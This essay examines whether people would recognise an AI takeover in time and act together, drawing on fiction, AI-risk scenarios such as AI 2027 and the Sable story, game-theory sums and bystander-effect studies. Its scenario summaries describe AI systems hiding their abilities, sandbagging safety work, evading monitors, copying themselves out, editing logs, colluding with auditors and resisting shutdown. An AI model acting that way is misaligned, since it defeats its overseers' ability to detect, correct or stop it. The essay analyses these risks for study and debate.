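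There had been plenty of earlier signs. A newspaper reports that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory. Helena, the wife of the general manager, Domin, supposes that their commander ordered it. A Robot called Radius tells her that he wants to be master over people, and she decides that he is mad. The factory's doctor examines him and cannot tell whether the trouble is stubbornness, anger or revolt. Helena has Radius spared from destruction, and he goes on to lead the siege. After a week without letters or telegrams, the mail boat arrives on time. The managers take this as proof that the revolt is over and drink to it, but the boat carries only the leaflets.

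Several people understand more than they let on. Domin ordered the gunboat six months earlier because he had noticed warning signs, but he tells Helena it is a pleasure boat. Human births have stopped. The universities have petitioned for limits on making Robots, but shareholders refuse, and armies and manufacturers want more. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, the doctor answers that nobody has the courage, because people would stone to death anyone who did. That sounds like the fear Kuran describes, which makes people hide what they want. But the doctor adds that it is more convenient to have Robots do the work, so most people may simply have wanted to keep them.

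The Robots write their leaflet for other Robots, who have a coordination problem of their own. A Robot that rebelled alone would go to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective ones. Because the leaflet's order goes to Robots throughout the world, each can expect the others to act. Domin sees the importance of this coordination too late. Minutes before he reads the leaflet, he describes a plan to build Robots of a different colour and language in every country, so that they would hate one another and never unite.

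Colossus has a decisive advantage from the day its makers switch it on. The United States gives it control of the nuclear missiles and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, so nobody can interfere with it. It detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two begin to communicate in a way no human can follow. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The governments restore the link and invent cover stories about a failed missile test and a meteorite.

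For a while, the leaders and their experts all clearly recognize the threat, and the public knows nothing. The experts use the time to plan how to secretly replace the missiles' triggers with fakes. Colossus watches them do it. It then arranges a worldwide broadcast, announces that it rules the world, and detonates two missiles to punish the sabotage, killing thousands of people.

Colossus's broadcast is about as public as possible, and it makes resistance harder. A threat deters only people who know about it, so Colossus needs everyone to know that it commands the missiles. Each of the ten officials would join a shutdown if she thought it more than 40% likely to succeed. If reprisals raised the loss from a failed attempt from 4 to 54, she would join only if she thought success more than 90% likely. For that, each colleague would have to be about 70% likely to join, instead of 46%. All ten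 could know the danger, and know that the others knew it, and still be less willing to act than before the announcement. This also assumes that a shutdown could work if enough people backed it, which is doubtful for a computer sealed in a mountain.

In *The Matrix*, the people who have left the simulation live in an underground city called Zion and know who the enemy is. In a sequel, the hero learns that the machines let the city exist to cope with people who reject the simulation, and periodically destroy it. The machines can tolerate some people recognizing the threat as long as most remain in the simulation.

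### What the stories take for granted

Most of these writers give their characters a single enemy. Skynet and Archos command their own machines, Colossus merges with Guardian, and the Robots in *R.U.R.* follow one organisation and have nearly identical faces. Real AI systems come from rival companies, and when one misbehaves, another may be harmless or even help to stop it. People would have to decide whether they were fighting one model, the company that made it or AI in general, and they could disagree about this even if they all agreed that something had gone wrong.

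The decisive attacks also cannot pass for accidents. A software fault could explain one car hitting one pedestrian, but not cars hunting pedestrians in every city. Čapek and Wilson both include smaller incidents, and in both works most people fail to draw the right conclusion from them. The hostility becomes unmistakable once the AI no longer needs to hide it. In many expert scenarios the AI hides its hostility until then, so it would declare it early only if it misjudged its own strength or lost its temper, as Radius does.

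Resistance also requires that some people survive and are able to act. A story about resistance needs living characters and a target they can attack, so its writer will choose an AI whose first strike leaves both. For the same reason, we can't estimate people's real chances from how often they win in stories.

Agreement on whom to fight tends to come easily too. In *Colossus*, Cold War enemies are soon sabotaging their own missiles together. Agreement is less complete in "The Second Renaissance", where some people protest alongside the robots, follow them into exile and eventually offer their own bodies as a source of power. In *R.U.R.*, the besieged managers decide to trade the only written formula for making more Robots to the Robots in return for escape, although Domin calls this selling the destiny of mankind. They then find that Helena, acting alone to try to close the factory, burned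 the formula that morning without telling anyone what the papers were, which leaves the group with nothing to bargain with.

### Could people win an open war?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that people could lose to AI systems even if they had a clear warning, believed it and agreed to fight. He sets aside whether or why AI systems would attack, and asks what would happen if they coordinated to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

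His argument does not depend on AIs being much cleverer than people. He imagines that in about 2036 somebody trains a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that one copy needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and grow to number billions.

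The natural response is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this could badly damage the AIs at first. If everyone could see that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore want what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting one for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

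Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. They might also remain unsure how serious the threat was. If they became sure, the AIs could by then be running in several places, some underground or hidden.

If this is right, the same alarm helps much less if it comes later. Shared recognition might be nearly sufficient while most of the servers are in a few known places that people can reach. After that, it might only start a war that people would lose. Karnofsky expects some early signs, but he doesn't expect them to be conclusive. He compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people mostly avoid doomed attacks and then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to join together.

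The argument has weak points. A large number of AIs does not amount to military strength, and the AIs would at first depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. Karnofsky replies that they could recruit human allies and operate robots, but he does not estimate how long they would need human labour, which may be the most important number in such a war.

He also assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He argues that having rival AIs to keep one another in check would not help if they were willing to work together against people, and he suggests in a footnote that they could open e-mail accounts and write to each other. But people would probably shut down an AI that rebelled alone, so each AI would need to expect the others to join, as the ten officials did. Copies of one model might manage this easily because they reason alike, but models from different companies might not.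 If any of those models reported the plan, people would get the early alarm that Karnofsky thinks could still matter.

### Do films shape what people expect?

Nobody has lived through a war with machines, so people may take their idea of one from fiction. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) notes that the franchise often comes up in debates about AI, robotics and nuclear apocalypse. Gale Anne Hurd, who produced the first film, has described it as a caution about the future of technology. But people could cite the film constantly without it having changed what any of them believe.

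*What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found a significant relationship between entertainment media and how people see AI. People who thought these media depict AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as "apocalyptic robots" or potential emotional partners than to imagine them taking over jobs or being used for surveillance.

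This is a correlation, so films may have taught these people to expect killer robots, or people who already expected them may find such films realistic. The finding is also about how people picture AI in general, which may not predict how they would interpret a particular incident. Communications of the ACM describes other possible influences. A German team linked negative views of AI to susceptibility to conspiracy beliefs, and British researchers who ran focus groups on military AI traced many assumptions to inaccurate stories on social media.

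If films do shape expectations, they could help or hinder shared recognition. *The Terminator* is so familiar that most people can assume others know it too, so it supplies some of the common background that Lewis thought people need to draw the same conclusion from an event. If armed machines began rounding people up, hardly anyone would wonder how their neighbours were interpreting it. But people who expect armed machines might overlook an AI that was quietly renting servers. The films may also make a sound warning easier to laugh at, since Karnofsky finds that many people think the idea of AI going to war with humans is comical.

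To separate these effects, researchers could show a film about killer robots to a random half of the participants, then describe the same ambiguous AI incident to everyone. They would need to ask participants how they interpreted the incident and how they expected the others to interpret it.

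## What do stories in which no clear warning comes assume?

AI researchers write takeover stories too, and theirs seldom include a warning as clear as cars hunting pedestrians. In some, the AI hides until it can win. In others, the signs are in full view, but people mistake each one for a fault to repair, or even for good news. In a few, insiders understand the danger but cannot get enough of the right people to act.

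Specialists disagree about which kind of scenario is most likely. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers how an existential catastrophe from AI would happen if one occurred. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a sudden superintelligence, 16% to AI systems that seek influence and eventually turn on people, and 18% to a gradual loss of control with no rebellion. They assigned the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

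### The AI hides

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger that 80,000 Hours describes, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to win, the "treacherous turn". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden sabotage in AI models, gives the example of a paperclip-making machine that obeys its observers until they can no longer switch it off, then turns everything into paperclips, including people.

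Bostrom splits such a takeover into a covert phase and an overt one. In the covert phase, the AI conceals its aims and abilities while it gathers resources. The overt phase begins when the AI no longer benefits from secrecy. People then get an unmistakable warning, but it is useless because the AI chose when to reveal itself, whether the covert phase lasted a weekend or twenty years.

Earlier accidents might even mislead people. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless lorries crash and military drones hit civilians. Investigators trace each accident to the AI's poor judgement, and smarter systems make fewer such mistakes. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, which has been true of every system so far. People who warn that the pattern will reverse must then explain why so many earlier warnings seem to have been false alarms.

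*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to King Lear's. Before dividing his kingdom, Lear asked his three daughters to declare publicly how much they loved him. Two flattered him, then turned on him once they had the land. The whole court heard the declarations, but they were poor evidence of loyalty because a disloyal daughter had every reason to say what a loyal one would.

The TrojAI evaluators tried to produce a treacherous turn on a small scale. They trained agents by trial and error in simple simulated worlds where betrayal earned more reward, with a signal or a second agent standing in for the human observer. No agent learned to betray, though the evaluators could easily create similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. So, at least in small agents, betrayal does not automatically appear wherever it would be rewarded. This result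 is weak evidence about large language models, because their training data includes descriptions of treacherous turns and they can reason about who is watching them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that current systems already show the ingredients of a treacherous turn, such as deception and an understanding of their own circumstances.

#### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI's concealment in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words, and it produces more than a trillion of them. A person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many words. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, includes these passages in its document *Differences between the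 Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape, all of which worked on earlier models. One of them should raise an alarm but doesn't, because Sable's way of thinking has drifted so far that the safeguard no longer recognises it. Sable starts hiding on purpose only after this. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it solves a few of the other problems instead because a proof would attract attention. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic to replace a smaller model with one of their own design. They also build a version that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows.

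Yudkowsky and Soares could have given people even less time. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence, but they worried that readers would find this less believable. The lead time in the story is therefore partly a literary choice and should not count as a forecast.

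The stories differ in how much the concealment depends on reasoning that people cannot read. The video makers have Sable reason in ordinary text and argue that the story works without any major breakthrough in how AI models are built. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, relies more on unreadable reasoning. It states that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story will change for the better. Ministers could also read such reasoning without an engineer to interpret it.

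#### Alarms about the wrong thing

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a company whose model, U3, has thought processes that nobody can follow. Some people at the company worry about this early on, but the company largely ignores the concern because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 secretly takes control of the company's computers, sabotages its safety measures and spreads to rival countries. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, and releases biological weapons. People in this story organise against each other on an enormous scale because they recognise other countries, rather than U3, as the threat.

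*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) tells a faster story with surprisingly many alarms. A researcher starts a routine training run and goes out to bars in San Francisco. At three in the morning the model's ability leaps, but this shows up on the monitoring graphs only as a small bump, and nobody is awake to see it. The model has read stories about a hostile AI called Clippy and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It then copies itself to an outside computer, and the tripwires meant to catch such a transfer do not fire.

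On Saturday, a cryptocurrency's developers work out how someone has been robbing them. They identify the flaw correctly but have no reason to suspect an AI. By Monday, security researchers are studying a worm that crossed the internet in fifteen minutes. Copies of Clippy drag the researchers into online quarrels and forge offensive posts in their names. When the researchers blame a coordinated attack, it sounds like an excuse.

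Also on Monday, a cautious government AI reaches the right conclusion and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They lack the authority to push it but may check for a false alarm, so they start the analysis again. Drones destroy the computer before the analysis is finished, and the authorities respond to what looks like environmental terrorism. On Wednesday somebody takes apart the code on an infected machine, and "a sliver of humanity" understands. On Thursday parts of the internet shut down under old plans, which causes a global recession. Some governments call the shutdown a Western act of war and try to break through it.

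Nearly everyone in the story notices something during the week, but hardly anyone can connect it to an AI. The story depends on bad luck and weak security at almost every step, and on an AI that improves enormously within days, so it gives little evidence of how likely such a week is. Its account of the double-check is easier to believe, because people who must never press the button by mistake will spend time making sure, and in a fast story they do not have that time.

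Clippy hurries because it cannot tell whether anyone has noticed it. If it had felt safe, it would have considered hiding for years or decades. The possibility of an alarm therefore gives people less time to prepare, even though no alarm has reached them.

### The signs look like faults or progress

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known story without a rebellion. Companies and governments train AI systems to improve things they can measure. A police system reduces reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crime, and a financial system increases wealth on paper. The systems grow more capable and take over more decisions, and human aims gradually lose influence over what happens. Some people point out where this is leading, but most of the figures look good, disasters are few, and no one could name a particular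 day on which people lost control.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) has many more warnings. In one, a factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it and reports excellent results for a quarter in which the factory earned nothing. The public hears about such cases, and developers respond to each by repairing the system and improving oversight, which works for a while. Eventually the systems seize the cameras and sensors by force, because controlling them is easier than satisfying the people who rely on them. Christiano commented that people in this story handle AI more competently than he expects them to in reality. They lose because the problem is also harder than he expects.

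Repairs can do harm in these stories by making the warnings stop. The danger arises when repairs work on today's systems but fail on much more capable ones, because each success gives people a reason to hand over more decisions. If developers could correct every fault in every future system, there would be no disaster, and if no repair ever worked, continuing accidents would probably frighten people into slowing down. A falling number of accidents could mean that the systems are getting safer or that they are getting better at avoiding the kinds of accident people look for, and people cannot tell which from the count alone.

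The trouble is easier to see in Andrew Critch's *Production Web* (2021). Companies automate everything, including their own management, and increasingly trade with one another at a speed people cannot follow. They maximise production and are so profitable that shareholders and captured regulators protect them. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. People come to share a certainty that the companies are working against human survival, but this makes no difference, because by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.

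Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people without any single AI wanting them to. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have a reason to give some weight to what people want. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. The institutions also influence one another, so a government that relies on AI companies for revenue has less reason to restrain them. Each change could look like ordinary economic growth. This account assumes that voters and officials do not use their power while they still have it. Jedlička complains that slow scenarios leave out this step.

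Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), the oldest story of this kind, may be the most pessimistic about recognition. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer free service, saying openly that their purpose is to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work, then forbid anything that might be dangerous, such as cooking with sharp knives. Sledge, who invented the humanoids on another planet and regrets it, tries to destroy the machine that controls them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that a tumour had made him imagine the whole thing.

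Underhill understands exactly what has happened, but he assures the humanoids that he is very happy, because they treat unhappiness as an illness and operate on unhappy people. Any neighbour who saw him would think he was content. In this way the humanoids enforce pluralistic ignorance. The town could be full of people who hate the humanoids and each believe that they are the only one.

### Too few people see it

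*AI 2027* begins its crisis with evidence that is good but inconclusive. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 to do most of its research. An older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as though it had been trying to do that work badly. Instruments that read Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the instruments are known for false positives. Together, the findings persuade the safety researchers, who write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4. *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught such an AI, so its story gives people a better chance than they might get.

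The company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October 2027 somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

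The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would reverse either result. Because the vote binds everyone, no member has to back a shutdown alone, unlike the ten officials, who had to act without knowing what the others would do. The members disagree about whether the evidence proves anything and how much harm a delay would do.

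If the committee in *AI 2027* continues, OpenBrain makes some quick changes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is still misaligned but more careful. It designs a successor, Agent-5, that understands the committee well enough to know what evidence would alarm it, and makes sure none appears. The safety researchers keep writing memos, but people remember earlier predictions of disaster that did not come true and discount the new ones. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

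By 2029, everyone in this ending knows that the AIs could easily defeat humanity if they tried, and this is close to common knowledge. People have no such knowledge of what the AIs intend. They trust the AIs more with each week that passes without harm, until in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain first locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to communicate in English. It then brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate frozen copies of the model from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all answer at first that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict each other under more detailed questioning. Evidence that they lied convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The copies want the same thing, but they lose because this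 time they are the ones who cannot coordinate on a story.

Public pressure helps decide the vote in the slower ending, although the same leak and the same anger come before the vote in both endings. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a way people might have stayed in control. The two endings show how much could depend on a small group, but they aren't evidence that a leak would have a 50% chance of working.

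#### A shutdown order that comes too late

In the slower ending, Agent-4 does nothing when people decide to shut it down, which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the ending's authors, has since admitted is a weakness. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) supposes that Agent-4 would resist, and that three American companies are nearly level.

The public gets an earlier warning in this version. While updating the software for a hospital network's medication dispensers, an AI called Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The developer finds from the logs that the AI knew of the risk and did not tell the engineers. After protests, Congress requires companies to submit their models for security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. When the memo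 about Agent-4 leaks a few months later, the public and the government respond more forcefully because of the hospital deaths.

One reader of the scenario doubted this, arguing that people forget terrorist attacks within days and that it might take about 10,000 accidental deaths to change policy. Neither number is based on evidence. The scenario also does not rely on the deaths alone, since unemployment has already made people angry, and an event may have more effect when people can cite it in support of a complaint they already have.

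The president orders a test in which Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. Agent-4 has already edited its own logs and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human experts are not certain, but they think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president decides that this probability is enough to order a shutdown.

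The United States acts too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The AI soon publishes itself online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Over a dozen governments refuse American inspections and start using the AI. They have all been able to read the published test results, and they know that Washington has too. But they trust different people to interpret the results, so they lack the shared standards that Lewis's account of common knowledge requires. The crisis ends with a treaty and a secret bargain that gives the two hostile AIs three-quarters of outer space. Kokotajlo thinks this much upheaval in a few months is a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although similar things often happen when the project runs the crisis as a role-playing exercise.

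### Is competitive pressure enough?

Writers of fast stories don't have to explain how people respond, but they do have to assume an AI that can go from almost nothing to beating everyone. In slow stories the AI can be less capable, because people hand it the factories, money and drones it will later use, but the writer has to explain more fully why people fail to stop it. The better people respond, the more capable the AI has to be for the story to end badly.

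Most slow stories use competition to explain the failure. History has precedents for and against this explanation. After the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s, the world kept burning more fossil fuel, because the benefits were immediate and much of the damage would fall later and on others. But the nuclear powers did not keep using their bombs in every war where doing so might have helped them. They had seen what the weapon did, and anyone who used it against another nuclear power could expect to suffer within the hour. A danger from AI would resemble the nuclear case if its effects were quick, certain and already familiar from some smaller disaster, but most slow stories describe something closer to the climate case.

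A small calculation shows how much competition can explain. Two evenly matched companies are racing. First place is worth 100 and second place 40, so an even race is worth 70 to each on average. If both pause long enough to remove the danger, each loses 7 through the delay and keeps 63. If either continues, a catastrophe may leave both with nothing. A company that pauses alone comes second.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both continue | Both pause | Continue while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival continues |
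|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 | 63 | 95 | 38 |
| 20% | 56 | 63 | 80 | 32 |
| 50% | 35 | 63 | 50 | 20 |

At every level of risk, a company does worse by pausing alone than by racing. Below about 10%, the companies do not want a joint pause. Between about 10% and 37%, both would be better off with one, but each would gain by cheating, so they need inspectors. Above about 37%, neither gains by cheating, and each will pause if it is confident that the other will. So as the danger becomes clearer, the companies move from a prisoners' dilemma to a coordination game, in which shared recognition could be enough for both to pause.

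Competition therefore explains why no company stops alone, but not why companies that agreed the risk was large would fail to stop together. A writer needs another reason for that, such as low or widely differing estimates of the risk, or no way to check who has stopped. Ambiguous warnings explain why the estimates might be low or differ. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would harm the companies themselves. If most of the harm fell on other people, the companies would have less reason to stop.

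Companies seem to see the problem in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI labs alarmed by a recent security incident wanted the government to step in. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted neutral rules, with checks, that would bind all of them at once. A report previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026) the same month recommended a verified slowdown by the United States and China, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. These requests and proposals count against stories in which nobody thinks of such a deal, though they do not show that anyone would keep to one.

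In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. He is losing, and he has heard a case for misalignment that frightens him. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. The calculation suggests that they refuse because they expect to win. Fear of falling behind cannot explain the refusal, since China is asking to stop as well. A company that is sure of coming first expects 100 from an accident-free race instead of 70, so at a 20% risk it would turn down a pause that an evenly matched company would welcome. The leading company has to believe in a much larger danger before it will stop, and it also controls most of the evidence.

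### The stories side by side

In the table, lead time starts at the first sign that somebody could have acted on. For the slow stories, lead time is only a rough guess.

| Story | Lead time | Clarity | Reach | Publicity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Very short | Low: the alarm stays silent | Galvanic's staff at most | None | None aimed at Sable |
| Clymer | Under two years | Low | Company staff | Low | The company ignores concerns; later, countries fight one another |
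| Gwern | About a week | Low until Wednesday | Wide for the disruption, tiny for its cause | Low | A partial internet shutdown, too late |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Years | Low | Wide | Low | Small repairs |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Years | High for each accident, low for the pattern | The public | High for each accident | Repairs and better oversight |
| *Production Web* | Years | Rises to certainty | Everyone | High at the end | Too late to stop the companies |
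| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Years, with no fixed end | Low: looks like growth | Everyone | Low | No serious opposition |
| *With Folded Hands* | None: the humanoids are already too strong | High once they start forbidding things | Everyone they serve | Low: objectors must seem happy | One failed act of sabotage |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About three months | Medium | The public | High | 6–4 to continue |
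| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About three months | Medium, then high for insiders | The public | High | 6–4 to slow down, then a shutdown |
| AI Futures Project's competing AIs | Months; no AI gains a decisive advantage | Medium | The public in many countries | High, but governments interpret it differently | A shutdown after a copy has escaped, then a treaty |

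## Do people need an alarm before they act on a danger?

Most stories of quiet defeat depend on the assumption that people will not act together on doubtful signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this assumption in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, eight years before he and Soares published the story of Sable. He predicted that no event would ever show everybody at once that the time had come to act on AI. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Grace wrote a long reply in 2021, and the two disagree about fires as well as AI.

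### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. He cannot remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke leave when the alarm rings. If they cared only about the chance of a fire, they would leave for the smoke and hesitate over the alarm.

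Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who see signs of a fire hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish. When an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. In the debate about AI, a "fire alarm" is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable, whether or not it is the best evidence of the danger.

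Yudkowsky also thinks that people who hesitate in a fire believe they are unsure about the danger when they are really unsure what everyone else thinks. He suggests a test of this for AI. Someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within some number of years may feel that this is too uncertain to act on. She can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting now seems much easier, her doubts about the date were not what was stopping her.

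He then argues that no advance in AI can serve as an alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what it means. Inventions often look distant until just before they arrive, even to the inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so they are even less likely to see what is coming.

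Impressive results are ambiguous too. When a program does something people thought was hard, they learn that AI has improved, but also that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly taught people something about chess. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, but he expected others to disagree, and neither side could prove its case. Leading researchers had published conditions for believing that AGI was near, such as seeing how to build it with current tools, finding that their work no longer felt difficult, or talking to an AI that seemed really clever. Yudkowsky argues that AGI would have nearly arrived by the time any of these conditions was met.

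Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected that experts' confident forecasts had little basis. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scores of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, around the time the two years ran out.

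Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace led. One group was asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Another group was asked nearly the same thing, when every occupation could be automated, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years. One reader of the essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, and may have made their last answer later to stay consistent.

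The essay is about signs that AGI is close. People could agree on those signs without agreeing that an AI was dangerous, and this gap in the essay matters more now than it did in 2017. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, everyone knows by 2029 that the AIs could win against humans, but most people trust them anyway.

Yudkowsky also writes that a country foolish enough to protect its bank accounts with unencrypted nine-digit passwords will not become competent after a thief publishes a hundred million of them. This gloomier claim fits badly with the rest of his argument. If governments are like that, the missing alarm is hardly the main problem, because they would mishandle the danger even after hearing one.

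### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence about fires comes mainly from one experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and some sat in groups of three real participants.

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups of real participants, or 38%. If each group member had behaved as students did alone, someone would have reported it in over 98% of the groups. Only three of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke, and only one did so in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant. With only eight groups, the true rate for groups could plausibly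 be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, but even 75% is far below 98%.

The result with the actors is more dramatic but less informative. Two calm people are a reason to think that nothing is wrong, so a student who went along with them was not being silly, as Grace points out. In the groups of three students, each person's only reason to be calm was that the other two seemed calm.

The students who had stayed put, though, said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been embarrassed. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or artificial smog, and two had thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley favoured the view that calm companions change how people interpret the smoke.

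The difference between these explanations matters for AI because an alarm would free people to act at once if they privately saw the danger but were ashamed to show it. If the calm of others had persuaded them that there was no danger, the alarm would also have to change their minds. The students' own accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, since someone who wants to avoid looking frightened has a motive to believe the smoke was steam.

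Believing that others know about a danger can also discourage people from acting, even when no one is watching. In an earlier experiment, the same two psychologists had participants listen to someone in another room who seemed to be having a seizure. Participants who thought four others could hear it too were much less likely to help than those who thought they were the only one, and the sole witnesses reacted in less than a third of the time on average. The supposed other listeners could not see them, so fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation. They may have left it to someone else to help, like the officials who stay out of a shutdown because they expect six colleagues to manage without them. An alarm does not solve this problem, and could make it worse by showing each person how many others know.

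### Fights, seizures and closed-circuit cameras

Psychologists call this general pattern the bystander effect. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that other people's presence reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. This effect is modest, and much smaller than the gap in the smoke-filled room.

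The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, when an attacker was present, when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing, and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise an emergency faster and more clearly when it is dangerous. An earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, shows how much this can matter. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. For some participants he was small and skinny, and for others he was large and brutish.

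| Situation | Acted when alone | Acted in company |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, with two calm actors | 75% | 10% |
| Smoke, in groups of three real participants | 75% | 38% of groups |
| Small violent man, one other person present | 50% | 6% |
| Large violent man, one other person present | 44% | 40% |

The woman needs only one witness to help. If two strangers each decide independently at the rates in the table, the chance that at least one of them helps is about 12% with the small man, compared with 50% for a lone witness. With the large man it is 64%, compared with 44%. So when the danger is plain, the woman can be more likely to get help from two witnesses than from one, even if each is slightly less likely to help.

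Recordings of real fights provide similar evidence. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten incidents, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage came from districts full of bars and nightclubs, so some of the helpers may have been drunk, as PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes. A busy street also has many potential helpers, so the nine-in-ten figure is weaker evidence that any one bystander would help.

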